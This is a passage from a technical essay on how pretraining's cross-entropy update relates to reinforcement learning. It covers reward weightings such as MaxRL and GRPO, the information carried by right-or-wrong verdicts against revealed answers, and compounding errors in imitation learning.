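Suppose the model instead samples a word and receives a reward of 1 for "piano" and 0 for anything else. On average, 95 guesses in 100 get a reward of 0 and leave the weights unchanged. The other five each produce the same update as pretraining. The average update is therefore (−0.025, −0.015, −0.0075, +0.0475), one twentieth of the pretraining update.

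A reward of 20, which is 1/0.05, makes the two updates equal on average. A successful guess now pushes the score of "piano" up by 19, and 0.05 × 19 is 0.95. But the variance is high, because a single guess gives either twenty times the right update or none, and the standard deviation is about 4.4 times the average. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of the update would require averaging about 1,900 guesses, whereas pretraining gets the exact value from one calculation.

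Subtracting a baseline from the reward lets wrong guesses contribute to the update too. The average reward here is 0.05 × 20 = 1, so with a baseline of 1 a wrong guess has a weight of −1. If the model guesses "table", its score goes down by 0.50, and the scores of "shelf", "floor" and "piano" go up by 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. "Shelf", which is also wrong, therefore gains six times as much as the correct word, "piano". The average over many guesses is still the pretraining update.

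A guess rarely matches a whole answer. If an answer has twenty tokens, each with a probability of one half, a guess would match it about once in a million tries and would then receive a reward of about a million. *GFT* (2026) accordingly describes supervised fine-tuning as a "degenerate RL setting" with an extremely sparse reward and high variance. This is true of the version with sampled answers, but actual fine-tuning uses the recorded answer directly, so it has none of this variance.

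### Guessing until the word comes up

The model could also keep guessing until it is right. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) describes this procedure. For each example, the model generates samples until one equals the recorded answer, and is then updated to make that answer more probable. No special reward is necessary, because the update after a match is exactly the supervised one. The procedure therefore maximises the ordinary log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the recorded data. Pretraining maximises the same quantity when it minimises cross-entropy. Davis and Recht call the procedure a new way to implement supervised learning, "albeit one that is not very practical".

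If the model gives the recorded word probability *p*, it needs 1/*p* guesses on average to produce that word, which is two for "table" and twenty for "piano". When the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, "table" is the recorded word half of the time and takes two guesses, so it adds one guess to the overall average. "Piano" is the recorded word one time in twenty and takes twenty guesses, so it also adds one. The same is true of every word in the vocabulary, so the four-word example needs an average of four guesses per sentence. A K2-Horizon model, with its 250,624 tokens, would need about 250,000 guesses per token of text.

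Each extra guess at a single token takes little computation. The weights don't change until a guess matches, so the network computes its probabilities only once per context and draws every guess at random from them. But guessing a whole answer means generating a new text each time.

This procedure is fully trial and error for each token. The model produces a token, can produce different ones in the same context, and learns only whether each was right. Its guesses determine when the update happens. The procedure fails the test of consequences in one respect, because the next context still comes from the recorded text. The scoring program has access to the recorded token, which Barto's definition allows.

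If such a model trained on the same text in the same order, it would end up with the same weights as a normally pretrained one, apart from rounding. Supervised learning can therefore be done by literal trial and error, and nobody could tell from the finished network which procedure produced it. The two procedures differ only in how they arrive at the update.

### What a plain reward would teach

For a single sentence, the factor 1/*p* changes only the speed of learning, since a plain reward of 1 gave an update in the same direction and one twentieth of the size. Over many sentences with different endings, the factor also changes what the model learns.

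Suppose each of the four words follows such contexts exactly as often as the model predicts. The pretraining updates then cancel out, as described earlier. Updates from a plain reward don't, because the model learns from half of its guesses when the recorded word is "table", but from only one in twenty when it is "piano". On average, each guess raises the score of "table" by 0.0675 and lowers the scores of the other three words.

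In the end, the model would always answer "table". That answer is right 50 per cent of the time, the highest rate possible, while sampling from the correct probabilities succeeds only 36.5 per cent of the time. But the model would lose the information that people also put books on shelves. A reward of 1/*p* makes up for how rarely the model guesses rare words correctly, and so keeps its probabilities in line with the text.

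### Tasks with many right answers

Each pretraining example has one target, but a model can work out 17 × 24 by many routes, and a checking program accepts all those that end in 408. Let *p* now be the pass rate, the probability that one sampled attempt is correct. It is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that end in the right answer. There are far too many of these to list, so we have to estimate ∇ ln *p* by sampling.

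In the usual form of reinforcement learning, the model maximises the expected reward, which is simply *p* if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares this with maximising ln *p*, the counterpart of the pretraining objective. The logarithm has a standard series:

ln *p* = −(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)²/2 − (1 − *p*)³/3 − …

The quantity (1 − *p*)ᵏ is the probability that *k* independent attempts all fail. One minus this is called pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Taking the gradient of the series gives

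∇ ln *p* = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Standard reinforcement learning uses only the first term, because pass@1 is the pass rate. With a pass rate of 0.05, the terms equal ∇*p* times 1, 0.95, 0.9025 and so on, and they add up to 20 times ∇*p*. The standard reinforcement learning update is therefore one twentieth of the likelihood update, as it was for the guesser with the plain reward.

The paper's method, MaxRL, recovers more of the series by averaging differently. Suppose a model makes *N* attempts and *K* succeed. REINFORCE adds up the gradients of the successful attempts and divides by *N*, while MaxRL divides by *K*. The paper proves that, on average, the result is exactly the sum of the first *N* terms. (The version used in practice includes a baseline and recovers *N* − 1 terms.) More attempts give REINFORCE a more accurate estimate of the same update, but in MaxRL they also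 move the update itself closer to the likelihood update. Guessing until success is the limiting case.

In the earlier example, one of four attempts at 17 × 24 was correct. With a baseline, the correct attempt had a weight of +0.75 and each of the others had −0.25. MaxRL divides these weights by the average reward, 0.25, which gives +3 and −1. Zhihong Shao and colleagues published GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) in 2024, and it is now a common choice for training reasoning models. It divides the weights by the standard deviation of the rewards instead, which gives about +1.73 and −0.58.

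All these methods multiply ∇*p* by a weight that depends only on the pass rate. The weight is 1 for expected reward, 1/*p* for likelihood and 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)) for GRPO. The table gives some values of the weight, using 16 terms of the series for MaxRL.

| Pass rate | Expected reward | GRPO | MaxRL, 16 terms | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 4.6 | 11.2 | 20 |
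| 0.50 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 4.6 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

GRPO gives hard problems more weight than expected reward does, but less than likelihood does. It also gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always solves, which none of the other methods do.

*From Language to Programs* (2017) trained models to translate instructions into small programs, and noted that the expected-reward and likelihood gradients have the same form. The expected-reward gradient weights each successful program by its probability, while the likelihood gradient weights it by its probability given success. *Learning from Executions for Semantic Parsing* (2021) reports that in initial experiments, training converged with the likelihood version but was hard to make converge with expected reward.

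### Does the weighting matter?

The clearest test in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* trains a network to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand categories. The network can copy the correct labels, using cross-entropy, or it can guess by sampling a category and receiving a reward of 1 for a match. REINFORCE made no meaningful progress from its low initial pass rate, even with a very large number of guesses per image. MaxRL used the same guesses and rewards, and with enough guesses it closely followed the cross-entropy run. The algebra therefore holds in a real network, but it takes many guesses per image.

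MaxRL also did better than its rivals on tasks where copying isn't possible. In one of the paper's experiments, a small model trained on a million different mazes, after a brief supervised phase so that it would sometimes succeed. MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze outperformed RLOO, a close relative of REINFORCE, with 128 attempts, and MaxRL with 16 outperformed GRPO with 128. On a fixed set of school mathematics problems, GRPO and RLOO peaked after about 10 passes through the data, and MaxRL overtook them after about 30.

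The largest experiments used language models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and about 50,000 mathematics problems. MaxRL matched or outperformed GRPO on all four benchmarks. When a perfect checker picked out the correct answers, MaxRL also needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples to achieve the same success. GRPO tends to lower pass@k for large *k* because the model loses some of its less common ways of solving problems. In seven of eight comparisons, MaxRL improved pass@k over both the GRPO model and the original one. However, MaxRL requires rewards that only mark answers as right or wrong, and a problem on which every attempt fails still produces no update.

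Davis and Recht doubt that any of these weightings is special. They show that several popular algorithms each maximise an increasing function of the pass rate. REINFORCE maximises the pass rate itself, rejection sampling maximises something close to its logarithm, and GRPO maximises the arcsine of its square root. A flexible enough model would reach the same optimum with all of them, a pass rate of 1 on every problem. They see no reason to prefer any other function to the plain pass rate, and compare the decision to choosing between two standard classification losses, neither of which has "magical properties".

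The ImageNet result is compatible with this argument but limits its practical value, because REINFORCE has the same optimum there and never got near it. The argument also doesn't carry over to pretraining, because it assumes that a correct answer to a question stays correct, whereas in recorded text the same context continues in different ways. As the books example showed, a plain reward then leads to a different optimum.

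### Removing the factor from fine-tuning

Wu and colleagues draw the opposite practical conclusion from the identity. They regard the factor 1/*p* as a defect of supervised fine-tuning, because it makes the implicit reward very large when the model gives the recorded token a low probability. Their remedy, which they call reward rectification or Dynamic Fine-Tuning, multiplies the loss on each token by the token's probability, treated as a constant. This changes the update from ∇ ln *p* to ∇*p*. In the example, "piano" would receive a push of 0.0475, the same as the guesser's average update with the plain reward, but the training software calculates it without any guessing.

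They fine-tuned five models on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions and tested them on five benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, had an average accuracy of 15.9 per cent before fine-tuning, 18.0 after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6 after the modified version. On a set of olympiad problems, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's accuracy from 15.9 to 12.6 per cent, while the modified version raised it to 27.1. The other four models also gained more from the modified version.

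The result was different for factual knowledge. On questions that people had typed into a search engine, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2 to 36.6 per cent, while the modified version lowered it to 30.1. Wu and colleagues explain that their method reinforces the model's existing predictions, which helps little when the model lacks the relevant fact. A plain reward would be expected to have this effect, because a new fact consists of tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and the modification shrinks the updates for those tokens.

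Li, He and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on three models in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*. The modified version again did much better in mathematics, with 32.8 against 15.5 per cent for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. In programming, it helped that model slightly but did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the two larger ones. For Qwen3-4B-Base, ordinary fine-tuning raised the average from 39.7 to 45.7 per cent, while the modified version raised it only to 40.0.

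Li and colleagues also correct the diagnosis that the factor 1/*p* makes the ordinary update explode. The rarity of the corresponding sample cancels that factor, so the push on the target's score is 1 − *p*, which can never exceed 1, however improbable the token. Their own explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning pushes equally hard on an improbable token whether the recorded answer contains something the model needs to learn or merely rephrases what the model would have written anyway.

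This also helps to explain why MaxRL improves training by adding a factor of 1/*p*, while reward rectification improves it by removing one. A rare success in MaxRL is an answer the model itself wrote and a checker confirmed, so it is worth a strong update, whereas an improbable token in someone else's solution may only reflect style. Wu and colleagues found that, after the modified fine-tuning, the tokens with the lowest probabilities were mostly words and punctuation marks such as "the", "let" and commas.

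### Changing the reward in pretraining

*Diversity or Precision?* applies the same idea to pretraining. Once cross-entropy has been expressed as a reward, it is natural to ask whether a different reward would prepare a model better for later reinforcement learning. The paper replaces 1/*p* with

(1/*p*) raised to the power (1 − *p*)^β

where β is a number chosen in advance. Setting β to 0 gives ordinary pretraining. A negative β increases the reward and concentrates the model's probability on fewer tokens. With the value the paper uses, −0.25, the reward for "table" rises from 2 to about 2.28 and the reward for "piano" from 20 to about 20.8. A β of 0.5 lowers them to about 1.63 and 18.5, and leaves the probabilities more spread out. Other versions change the reward for wrong tokens. One gives −0.1 to every wrong token outside the model's hundred most probable ones, and another gives +0.1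 to the wrong tokens among that hundred.

The researchers pretrained models with between 1 and 20 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, then midtrained the larger ones on 100 billion tokens. Final perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, was similar under all the rewards. They then trained the larger models on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning.

During reinforcement learning, the models with the more peaked distribution (β = −0.25) consistently did better than those with the flatter one, both in average accuracy and in the probability of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts. This may be surprising, since a flatter distribution should lead a model to try a greater variety of solutions. But the models with the flatter distribution quickly lost their variety, and their answers became much shorter. Penalising the improbable wrong tokens also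 worked well, especially for the model with 10 billion parameters.

A likely reason is that variety helps only if some attempts succeed. A solution may contain hundreds of tokens, and a small chance of a bad token at each step adds up to a large chance of failure. The peaked models still varied enough to cover different solutions, as their results over 64 attempts show. But all the reinforcement learning tests were in mathematics, where a single mistake can ruin an answer, so the result may not extend to tasks such as writing stories.

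Zhu and colleagues found that keeping more variety helped, though at a different stage. Ordinary fine-tuning over about ten passes through the same mathematics solutions steadily concentrated their models' probabilities. Their method stops raising a token's probability once it exceeds the probability under a recent version of the model by a set proportion (28 per cent in the main experiments). This preserved more variety, and the models did slightly better in mathematics after later reinforcement learning (53.3 against 52.4 per cent for one model) and clearly better on other subjects. The two findings needn't conflict, because a model that repeats a small dataset many times can become confident by memorising the solutions, which is less of a danger in a single pass through 500 billion tokens.

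All three modifications use ideas from reinforcement learning, but none makes the model guess during the supervised stage. Zhu and colleagues say theirs is "not a policy-gradient RL method". The experiments are therefore evidence about how strongly a model should learn from each recorded token, but not about whether it would benefit from making its own attempts.

### Where the equivalence stops

The identity equates the pretraining update with an average over guesses. Training software can calculate this average without guessing, just as someone can work out that a fair die averages 3.5 without throwing it. Only the target token's term in the sum over the vocabulary is nonzero, and the software calculates that term directly. Pretraining therefore still lacks an attempt and variation, even though its update equals the average update from a particular kind of trial and error.

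The calculation is possible only because the target is known. A scorer who rewards the guess "piano" must know the target too, and could reveal it instead, which would give the model far more information than marking each guess right or wrong. To set the reward at 1/*p*, the scorer would also need to know the probability the model gave the word. Ordinary rewards don't depend on how probable the action was. Thorndike's cats, for example, found the same food outside the box however unlikely they had been to pull the loop.

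Because the reward for a correct guess is 1/*p*, the average reward is always *p* × 1/*p* = 1. The full-size training step described earlier raised the probability of "piano" from 0.05 to 0.165. The model would then guess correctly more than three times as often, but the reward for each correct guess would fall from 20 to about 6, so its average reward would stay at 1. Li and colleagues point out that the formula gives the same expected gradient as cross-entropy but is not the derivative of an expected reward. That derivative is zero, and the formula works only if the software treats the reward as a constant when it takes the gradient. Pretraining improves the model's log-likelihood, but the model does not learn to increase any reward.

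The equivalence also holds for only one token at a time. Under teacher forcing, the next context comes from the recorded text whatever the model guesses, so the model gets no practice in continuing from its own words, which it must do later to write whole answers.

Finally, the identity holds only when there is a single target. One correct solution to 17 × 24 might add 17 × 20 and 17 × 4, and another might subtract 3 × 24 from 20 × 24. If the training data contain only the first, copying it makes the second less probable wherever the two diverge. If the model instead samples until a checker accepts its answer, training makes whichever solution it found more probable. The two procedures therefore give different updates, even on average. Davis and Recht note that the logarithm of the pass rate then has no natural interpretation as a likelihood, because it doesn't measure the probability of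 a single recorded answer.

Guessing also has a limit that copying doesn't, because it needs a successful sample. Davis and Recht point out that no policy-gradient method can make progress if neither the model nor its developers can produce a correct answer. In pretraining, by contrast, a token that the model gives a probability of one in a billion still produces an update of almost full strength the first time it appears.

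## Information counts: a revealed answer against a verdict of right or wrong

A model that guesses until it produces the recorded word can end up with the same weights as a normally pretrained one, but only after many more attempts. Information theory gives a way to measure how much the model can learn from each attempt. The surprise of an outcome, in bits, is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the learner gave that outcome beforehand. Heads on a fair coin carries 1 bit, and an outcome with a probability of one in eight carries 3. Pretraining uses the same quantity as its loss but measures it in nats, so the 3.0 nats for "piano" equal 4.3 bits. Entropy is the average surprise over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For "table", "shelf", "floor" and "piano", with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, it is 1.65 bits.

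### Patel's comparison

Dwarkesh Patel has compared pretraining with reinforcement learning in these terms, using an answer one token long to keep the sums simple. A learner that sees the right answer gains −log₂ *p* bits. A learner that finds out only whether its own guess was right gains, on average, at most the entropy of that yes-or-no outcome:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

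Here *p* is the pass rate.

| Probability of the right answer | Bits from seeing it | Average bits from a verdict on a guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |
| 0.05 | 4.3 | 0.29 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The top row describes an untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Seeing the target once gives this model as much information as about 92,000 verdicts. Nearly every verdict is "wrong", which carries little information because it is so predictable. A "right" carries 16.6 bits, as much as seeing the target, but it comes up only once in 100,000 guesses.

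If the model keeps guessing until it succeeds, it needs 100,000 guesses on average, and 100,000 × 0.00018 is about 18 bits. This is close to the 16.6 bits from a revealed answer because the model ends up knowing the same thing. The extra 1.4 bits come from counting every verdict as new information, even when the model repeats a guess that has already failed. A learner that remembered its failures would get exactly 16.6 bits. Verdicts can therefore provide the whole answer, but very slowly, and the number of guesses needed varies a great deal. To have a 95 per cent chance of guessing the word at least once, the model would need about 300,000 guesses.

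Patel concludes that verdicts rival answers as a source of information only late in training, when the model already succeeds fairly often. He plots the pass rate on a logarithmic scale, so low values take up most of the chart. His reason is that each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computing. This is open to question, because the scaling laws he relies on describe how the loss falls with more computing, and a logarithmic scale of the error rate would instead stretch out the steps from 90 to 99 to 99.9 per cent correct. But the basic point doesn't depend on the chart. A weak model nearly always fails at a hard task, so one more failure gives it almost no information. Patel uses the same reasoning to explain why self-play has worked so well in games. An opponent of about equal strength keeps the chance of winning near one half, where a verdict carries the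 most information.

### What a verdict leaves open

A verdict can't give more information than the answer itself, although the bottom row of the table seems to show it giving three times as much at a pass rate of 0.9. Anyone who knows both the guess and the answer can work out the verdict by comparing them. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in Shannon's theory, deterministic processing cannot add information. The paper argues that this result misleads when an observer has limited computing power, but checking whether two tokens match takes hardly any.

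The apparent advantage arises because the two columns measure different things. The 0.15 bits are the surprise of a single outcome, in which the likely answer turns out to be correct. The 0.47 bits are an average that also includes the one case in ten in which it turns out to be wrong, which is much more surprising. A fair comparison averages over the possible answers on both sides:

entropy of the answer = entropy of the verdict + (1 − *p*) × entropy of the answers that remain after "wrong"

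Suppose ten other words share the remaining 0.1 equally. The last term is then 0.1 × 3.32, or 0.33 bits, so seeing the answer is worth 0.80 bits on average, while the verdict is still worth 0.47. In the example with four words, seeing the answer is worth 1.65 bits. A verdict is worth 1 bit if the model guesses "table", 0.29 if it guesses "piano", and 0.87 on average if it samples its guesses. Verdicts therefore no longer have an advantage at high pass rates. The top row of the table doesn't change, because all the answers there are equally surprising.

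With only two possible answers, the last term is zero, and Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2024) note in *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* that the two kinds of feedback are then the same. Evaluative feedback becomes instructive, because "wrong" identifies the right answer. Widrow's blackjack player treated its losses in much this way, although losing a hand doesn't prove that the opposite decision would have won. The two-answer case also shows that counting bits can't settle whether a procedure is trial and error, because a learner that guesses can receive exactly the same information as one that watches without attempting an answer.

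Learning only whether an answer was right or wrong becomes a greater disadvantage as the number of possible answers grows. Theorists study this as a game in which a learner labels one item after another, and either sees the correct label each time or finds out only whether its own label was correct. Daniely and Halbertal (2013), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, compared the error rates in the two versions. With *k* possible labels, the error rate with verdicts is at most 8*k* log *k* times the rate with revealed labels if one of the rules the learner is considering fits every item. If none does, the ratio grows roughly with the square root of *k*. For the first case, Filmus and colleagues proved that a learner allowed to guess at random makes at most a constant times *k* as many mistakes with verdicts as with revealed labels, and that no better guarantee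 holds in general. *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification* (2024) adds that the gap also depends on how many rules the learner has to choose among, and reaches its full size when there are many. These results describe the worst case, so they don't predict how a particular language model would perform.

The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes a very small test in which a neural network had to memorise a number between 1 and *N*. When training showed it the number, it needed 2 episodes, whatever the size of *N*. With verdicts alone, it needed 19 episodes for *N* = 10, 129 for *N* = 100 and 599 for *N* = 500. The post counts each verdict as one full bit, which gives a ratio of 6.6 to 1 for *N* = 100, but the measured ratio is about 65 to 1. The entropy formula comes much closer. By that formula, a verdict on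 a guess with a one per cent chance of being right carries about 0.08 bits, which gives a ratio of about 82 to 1 (6.6 divided by 0.08).

### Bits per token

So far each guess has been a single token, but in practice a verdict usually comes only after a whole answer. Patel expresses the information gained per unit of computing as samples per unit of computing times bits per sample. Reinforcement learning usually does worse than pretraining on both.

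The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the combined effect in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Picking out one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Once a model has learned how common each token is, the next token carries about 11 bits. Once the model can also use the context, the token carries about 3, which Ord takes as typical of most of pretraining. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens for each competition mathematics problem, and the May 2025 version wrote about 23,000, so one verdict per answer provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. For long tasks, such as software projects that take a person more than an hour, Ord guesses that an attempt takes a million tokens, so the verdict provides less than a millionth of a bit per token.

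The argument predates reasoning models. In slides from January 2017, LeCun (2017), then head of AI research at Facebook, estimated that reinforcement learning provides "a few bits for some samples", supervised learning 10 to 10,000 bits per sample, and predicting video frames millions of bits per sample.

John Schulman uses the same kind of count to make a testable prediction in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a model's weights and trains a much smaller set of new ones. If a rollout supplies only about one bit, a small set should have room for everything the model learns from reinforcement learning. One experiment used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. The smallest possible LoRA for the 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million weights, and it learned as well as full training, in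 which every weight can change. In supervised training on larger datasets, small LoRAs fell behind, as expected if they had run out of room. By the same count, the 5.3 million attempts used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or two thirds of a megabyte.

These figures are upper limits that developers can raise. Ord mentions partial credit but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) points out that with a reward for every token, the information per rollout can grow with the rollout's length, so one bit per rollout is a design choice and not a limit of reinforcement learning. But a more detailed reward can also mislead. When the network that memorised numbers received a reward for getting closer, it needed 7,004 episodes for *N*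 = 10 and had not succeeded after 10,000 for *N* = 100.

Kevin Lu tested how much denser feedback helps in Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025). Lu first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning. This model then acted as a teacher for a fresh copy of the original, scoring every token the copy wrote. The copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and used 50 to 100 times less computing. The gain is large but far smaller than the difference in bits of feedback, since each attempt could contain thousands of tokens. The comparison also leaves out the computing needed to produce the teacher. Lu interprets the result to mean that reinforcement learning uses most of its computing to search for good strategies, which can be taught quickly once a model has found them.

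Ord's 3 bits per pretraining token need a different correction, because they measure how surprising a token is rather than how much the model learns from it. A model that already gives the four words their true frequencies has nothing left to learn, yet each new sentence still carries 1.65 bits on average. Finzi and colleagues separate random information, which an observer with given computing power can't predict, from structural information, which it can absorb and reuse. LeCun's slides contain a similar warning about the millions of bits: "But these are unreliable bits!" Ord checks his estimate against GPT-4, whose roughly 10¹² parameters and roughly 10¹³ training tokens work out at about 3 bits of storage per token. This shows that the model had room for 3 bits per token, but not that it learned that much.

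### Millidge's reply: which bits the task needs

The number of bits alone does not explain how well reinforcement learning works. The AI researcher Beren Millidge pointed out in July 2026 that it often takes a language model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance within a few hundred or a few thousand steps, and sometimes brings clear gains within ten. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 512 attempts per step, so ten steps supplied at most 5,120 bits. At 3 bits per token, pretraining would get the same amount of information from about 1,700 tokens, or roughly three pages of text. Three more pages of pretraining would be unlikely to make a model noticeably better at mathematics.

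Millidge's explanation is that the bits are about different things. A verdict on a solution is about success at the task, which developers want to improve. Most of the surprise in a text is about other things, such as which of two synonyms the writer preferred. For any particular task, pretraining therefore supplies far more information than reinforcement learning, but with a much lower signal-to-noise ratio.

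Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, describe how verdicts of right or wrong could separate useful features from irrelevant ones. A model's attempts at a problem differ in many ways, most of which don't affect success. Over many attempts, the effects of features that go with success add up, while the effects of other features cancel out. A worked solution in a fine-tuning dataset doesn't show which of its features matter, so the model has to learn the writer's phrasing along with the method.

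One test of the idea trained a model with 7 billion parameters by changing only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. On a set of school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 76 to 91 per cent, while supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 numbers raised it to 83 per cent. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95 per cent and supervised fine-tuning reached 84 per cent. The 13-number reinforcement learning run produced about 90,000 verdicts, but the change it made to the model fits into 208 bits.

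This is good evidence that a small change was enough and that training on verdicts found it better than training on demonstrations did. It is weaker evidence about learning to reason. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, such as by writing longer answers. The model came from the Qwen family, whose pretraining data may have included similar problems. Llama models needed about ten times as many adjustable numbers to do equally well, and all the tests were in mathematics.

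The distinction between the number of bits and their relevance explains why reinforcement learning depends on pretraining. A few thousand relevant bits can improve a model that is already close to doing the task, but they can't teach it a language. The distinction also explains the use of midtraining, which can bring a model close enough for some of its attempts to succeed, and suggests that the gains should be limited to the rewarded tasks and similar ones. Ord gives the raw counts more weight but expects much the same. He hypothesizes that reinforcement learning can produce great depth in the tasks developers choose, but little of the breadth that came with pretraining, where models picked up skills nobody had aimed for.

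Other parts of Millidge's argument are less secure. He describes the single bit from a rollout as all signal, though possibly with high variance. The verdict is about the right thing, but it doesn't identify which tokens led to the result, as with the clumsy steps in a correct answer to 17 × 24. A checking program can also mark a correct solution wrong because of its formatting, as Millidge mentions.

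He also argues that, if the number of bits were decisive, fine-tuning a model on its own successful solutions should work better than reinforcement learning, because the loss then covers every token. He reports that it works less well in practice. But the model wrote those solutions itself, so the only new information about the task is which of them passed. *sft v rl* notes that selecting rollouts this way reduces the information to about one bit per rollout. The comparison can't show that relevant bits beat a larger number of irrelevant ones, because neither method receives the larger number.

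Millidge's account of what happens inside the network is the most speculative part. He pictures the loss as a landscape of valleys within valleys. In his view, the noise of pretraining keeps the model out of the narrowest valleys, and the cleaner signal of reinforcement learning lets it drop into one that suits a particular task. He labels the whole essay speculative and does not measure the signal-to-noise ratio in either kind of training. One could test the idea by comparing how much of an update from ordinary text and how much of an update from rewards changes the model in a direction that improves the task.

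## Theory: what a learner gains from acting on its own attempts

Counting bits treats every example separately. But when a model writes text, each word it produces becomes part of the input for its next prediction, and teacher forcing gives it no practice at continuing from its own output. Theorists have studied what a learner loses from this lack of practice and whether it needs trial and error to make up for it.

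### Compounding errors

A self-driving car that learns from recordings of a good driver gets examples mostly from the middle of the lane. If a small steering error takes it towards the edge of the road, it has few recorded actions to copy there, so its next error is likely to be worse. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the total loss from such errors can grow with the square of the length of the task.

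Suppose a task has *T* steps and the imitator errs with probability ε per step in the situations that the expert visited. The chance that it makes a first mistake is at most *T*ε. In the worst case, it then makes a mistake at every remaining step, for a total of at most *T* mistakes. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most *T*²ε.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a formula for a sequence-prediction case that Kääriäinen worked out in 2006. In this case, a model has to repeat one symbol and does so by copying the previous one. If it writes B instead of A by mistake, it keeps writing B until a second mistake takes it back to A. For ε = 0.001, the formula gives the following numbers of mistakes.

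| Length *T* | With the correct previous symbol supplied (*T*ε) | Continuing from its own output | Upper bound (*T*²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 17.7 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |

Going from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the mistakes, although the model is just as accurate at each step as before.

Ross and his co-authors proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner first copies the expert's recordings. It then performs the task itself, and the expert records the right action for every situation the learner reached. The learner adds these answers to the dataset, retrains on all of it, and repeats the cycle. The bound becomes *uT*ε, where ε is now the error rate in the learner's own situations and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total number of mistakes if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With *u*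 = 1, *T* = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.1 mistakes instead of 10. If a single mistake can ruin the rest of the task, *u* may be as large as *T*, and the advantage disappears.

In a racing game, more recordings of a human player did not help an imitator stay on the track, because the laps were very similar and taught it little about recovering from errors. With DAgger, it stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the imitator often got stuck when it stood right against one. DAgger collected data on what the expert would do in these situations.

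In the experiment closest to next-token prediction, a classifier read handwritten words letter by letter. It got 82 per cent of letters right when it looked at each one separately, and 83.6 per cent when it was given the correct previous letter during training, as in teacher forcing. With DAgger, which trained it with its own previous guesses as input, it reached 85.5 per cent.

Like on-policy distillation, DAgger instructs the learner instead of scoring it. The improvement from *T*² to *T* therefore comes from practising in the situations the learner's own actions lead to, and doesn't depend on evaluative feedback.

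### When copying alone avoids the extra factor

For more than a decade, these results were a standard argument against plain behavioural cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that cloning can often avoid the extra factor of *T* without any correction if it uses the logarithmic loss, as pretraining does.

The older analysis starts from the error rate per step, whereas Foster and his co-authors start from the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a sequence. Until the first departure, both have gone through identical situations, so this chance is the same on the expert's sequences as on the learner's, and training on the expert's loses nothing. After a departure, the learner can lose at most *T*, so if it departs in one sequence out of a hundred and *T* is 100, the expected loss is at most 1. Minimising the logarithmic loss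 keeps the chance of a departure low, because it selects the policy that makes the complete recorded sequences most probable. The chance of a departure shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations and need not grow with their length.

The proof requires that the expert be deterministic, that the learner's network be able to represent the expert's policy exactly, and that the policy use the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does at every position. Under these conditions, Foster and colleagues also prove that no method that lets the learner consult the expert does better in general. The *T*²ε theorem is still true, but it applies when we know only the learner's error rate per step.

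In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall stayed the same or shrank slightly as the task became longer. Small tests on text generation gave similar but less clear results. Correction by the expert can still help if, for example, the learner has a separate policy for every step.

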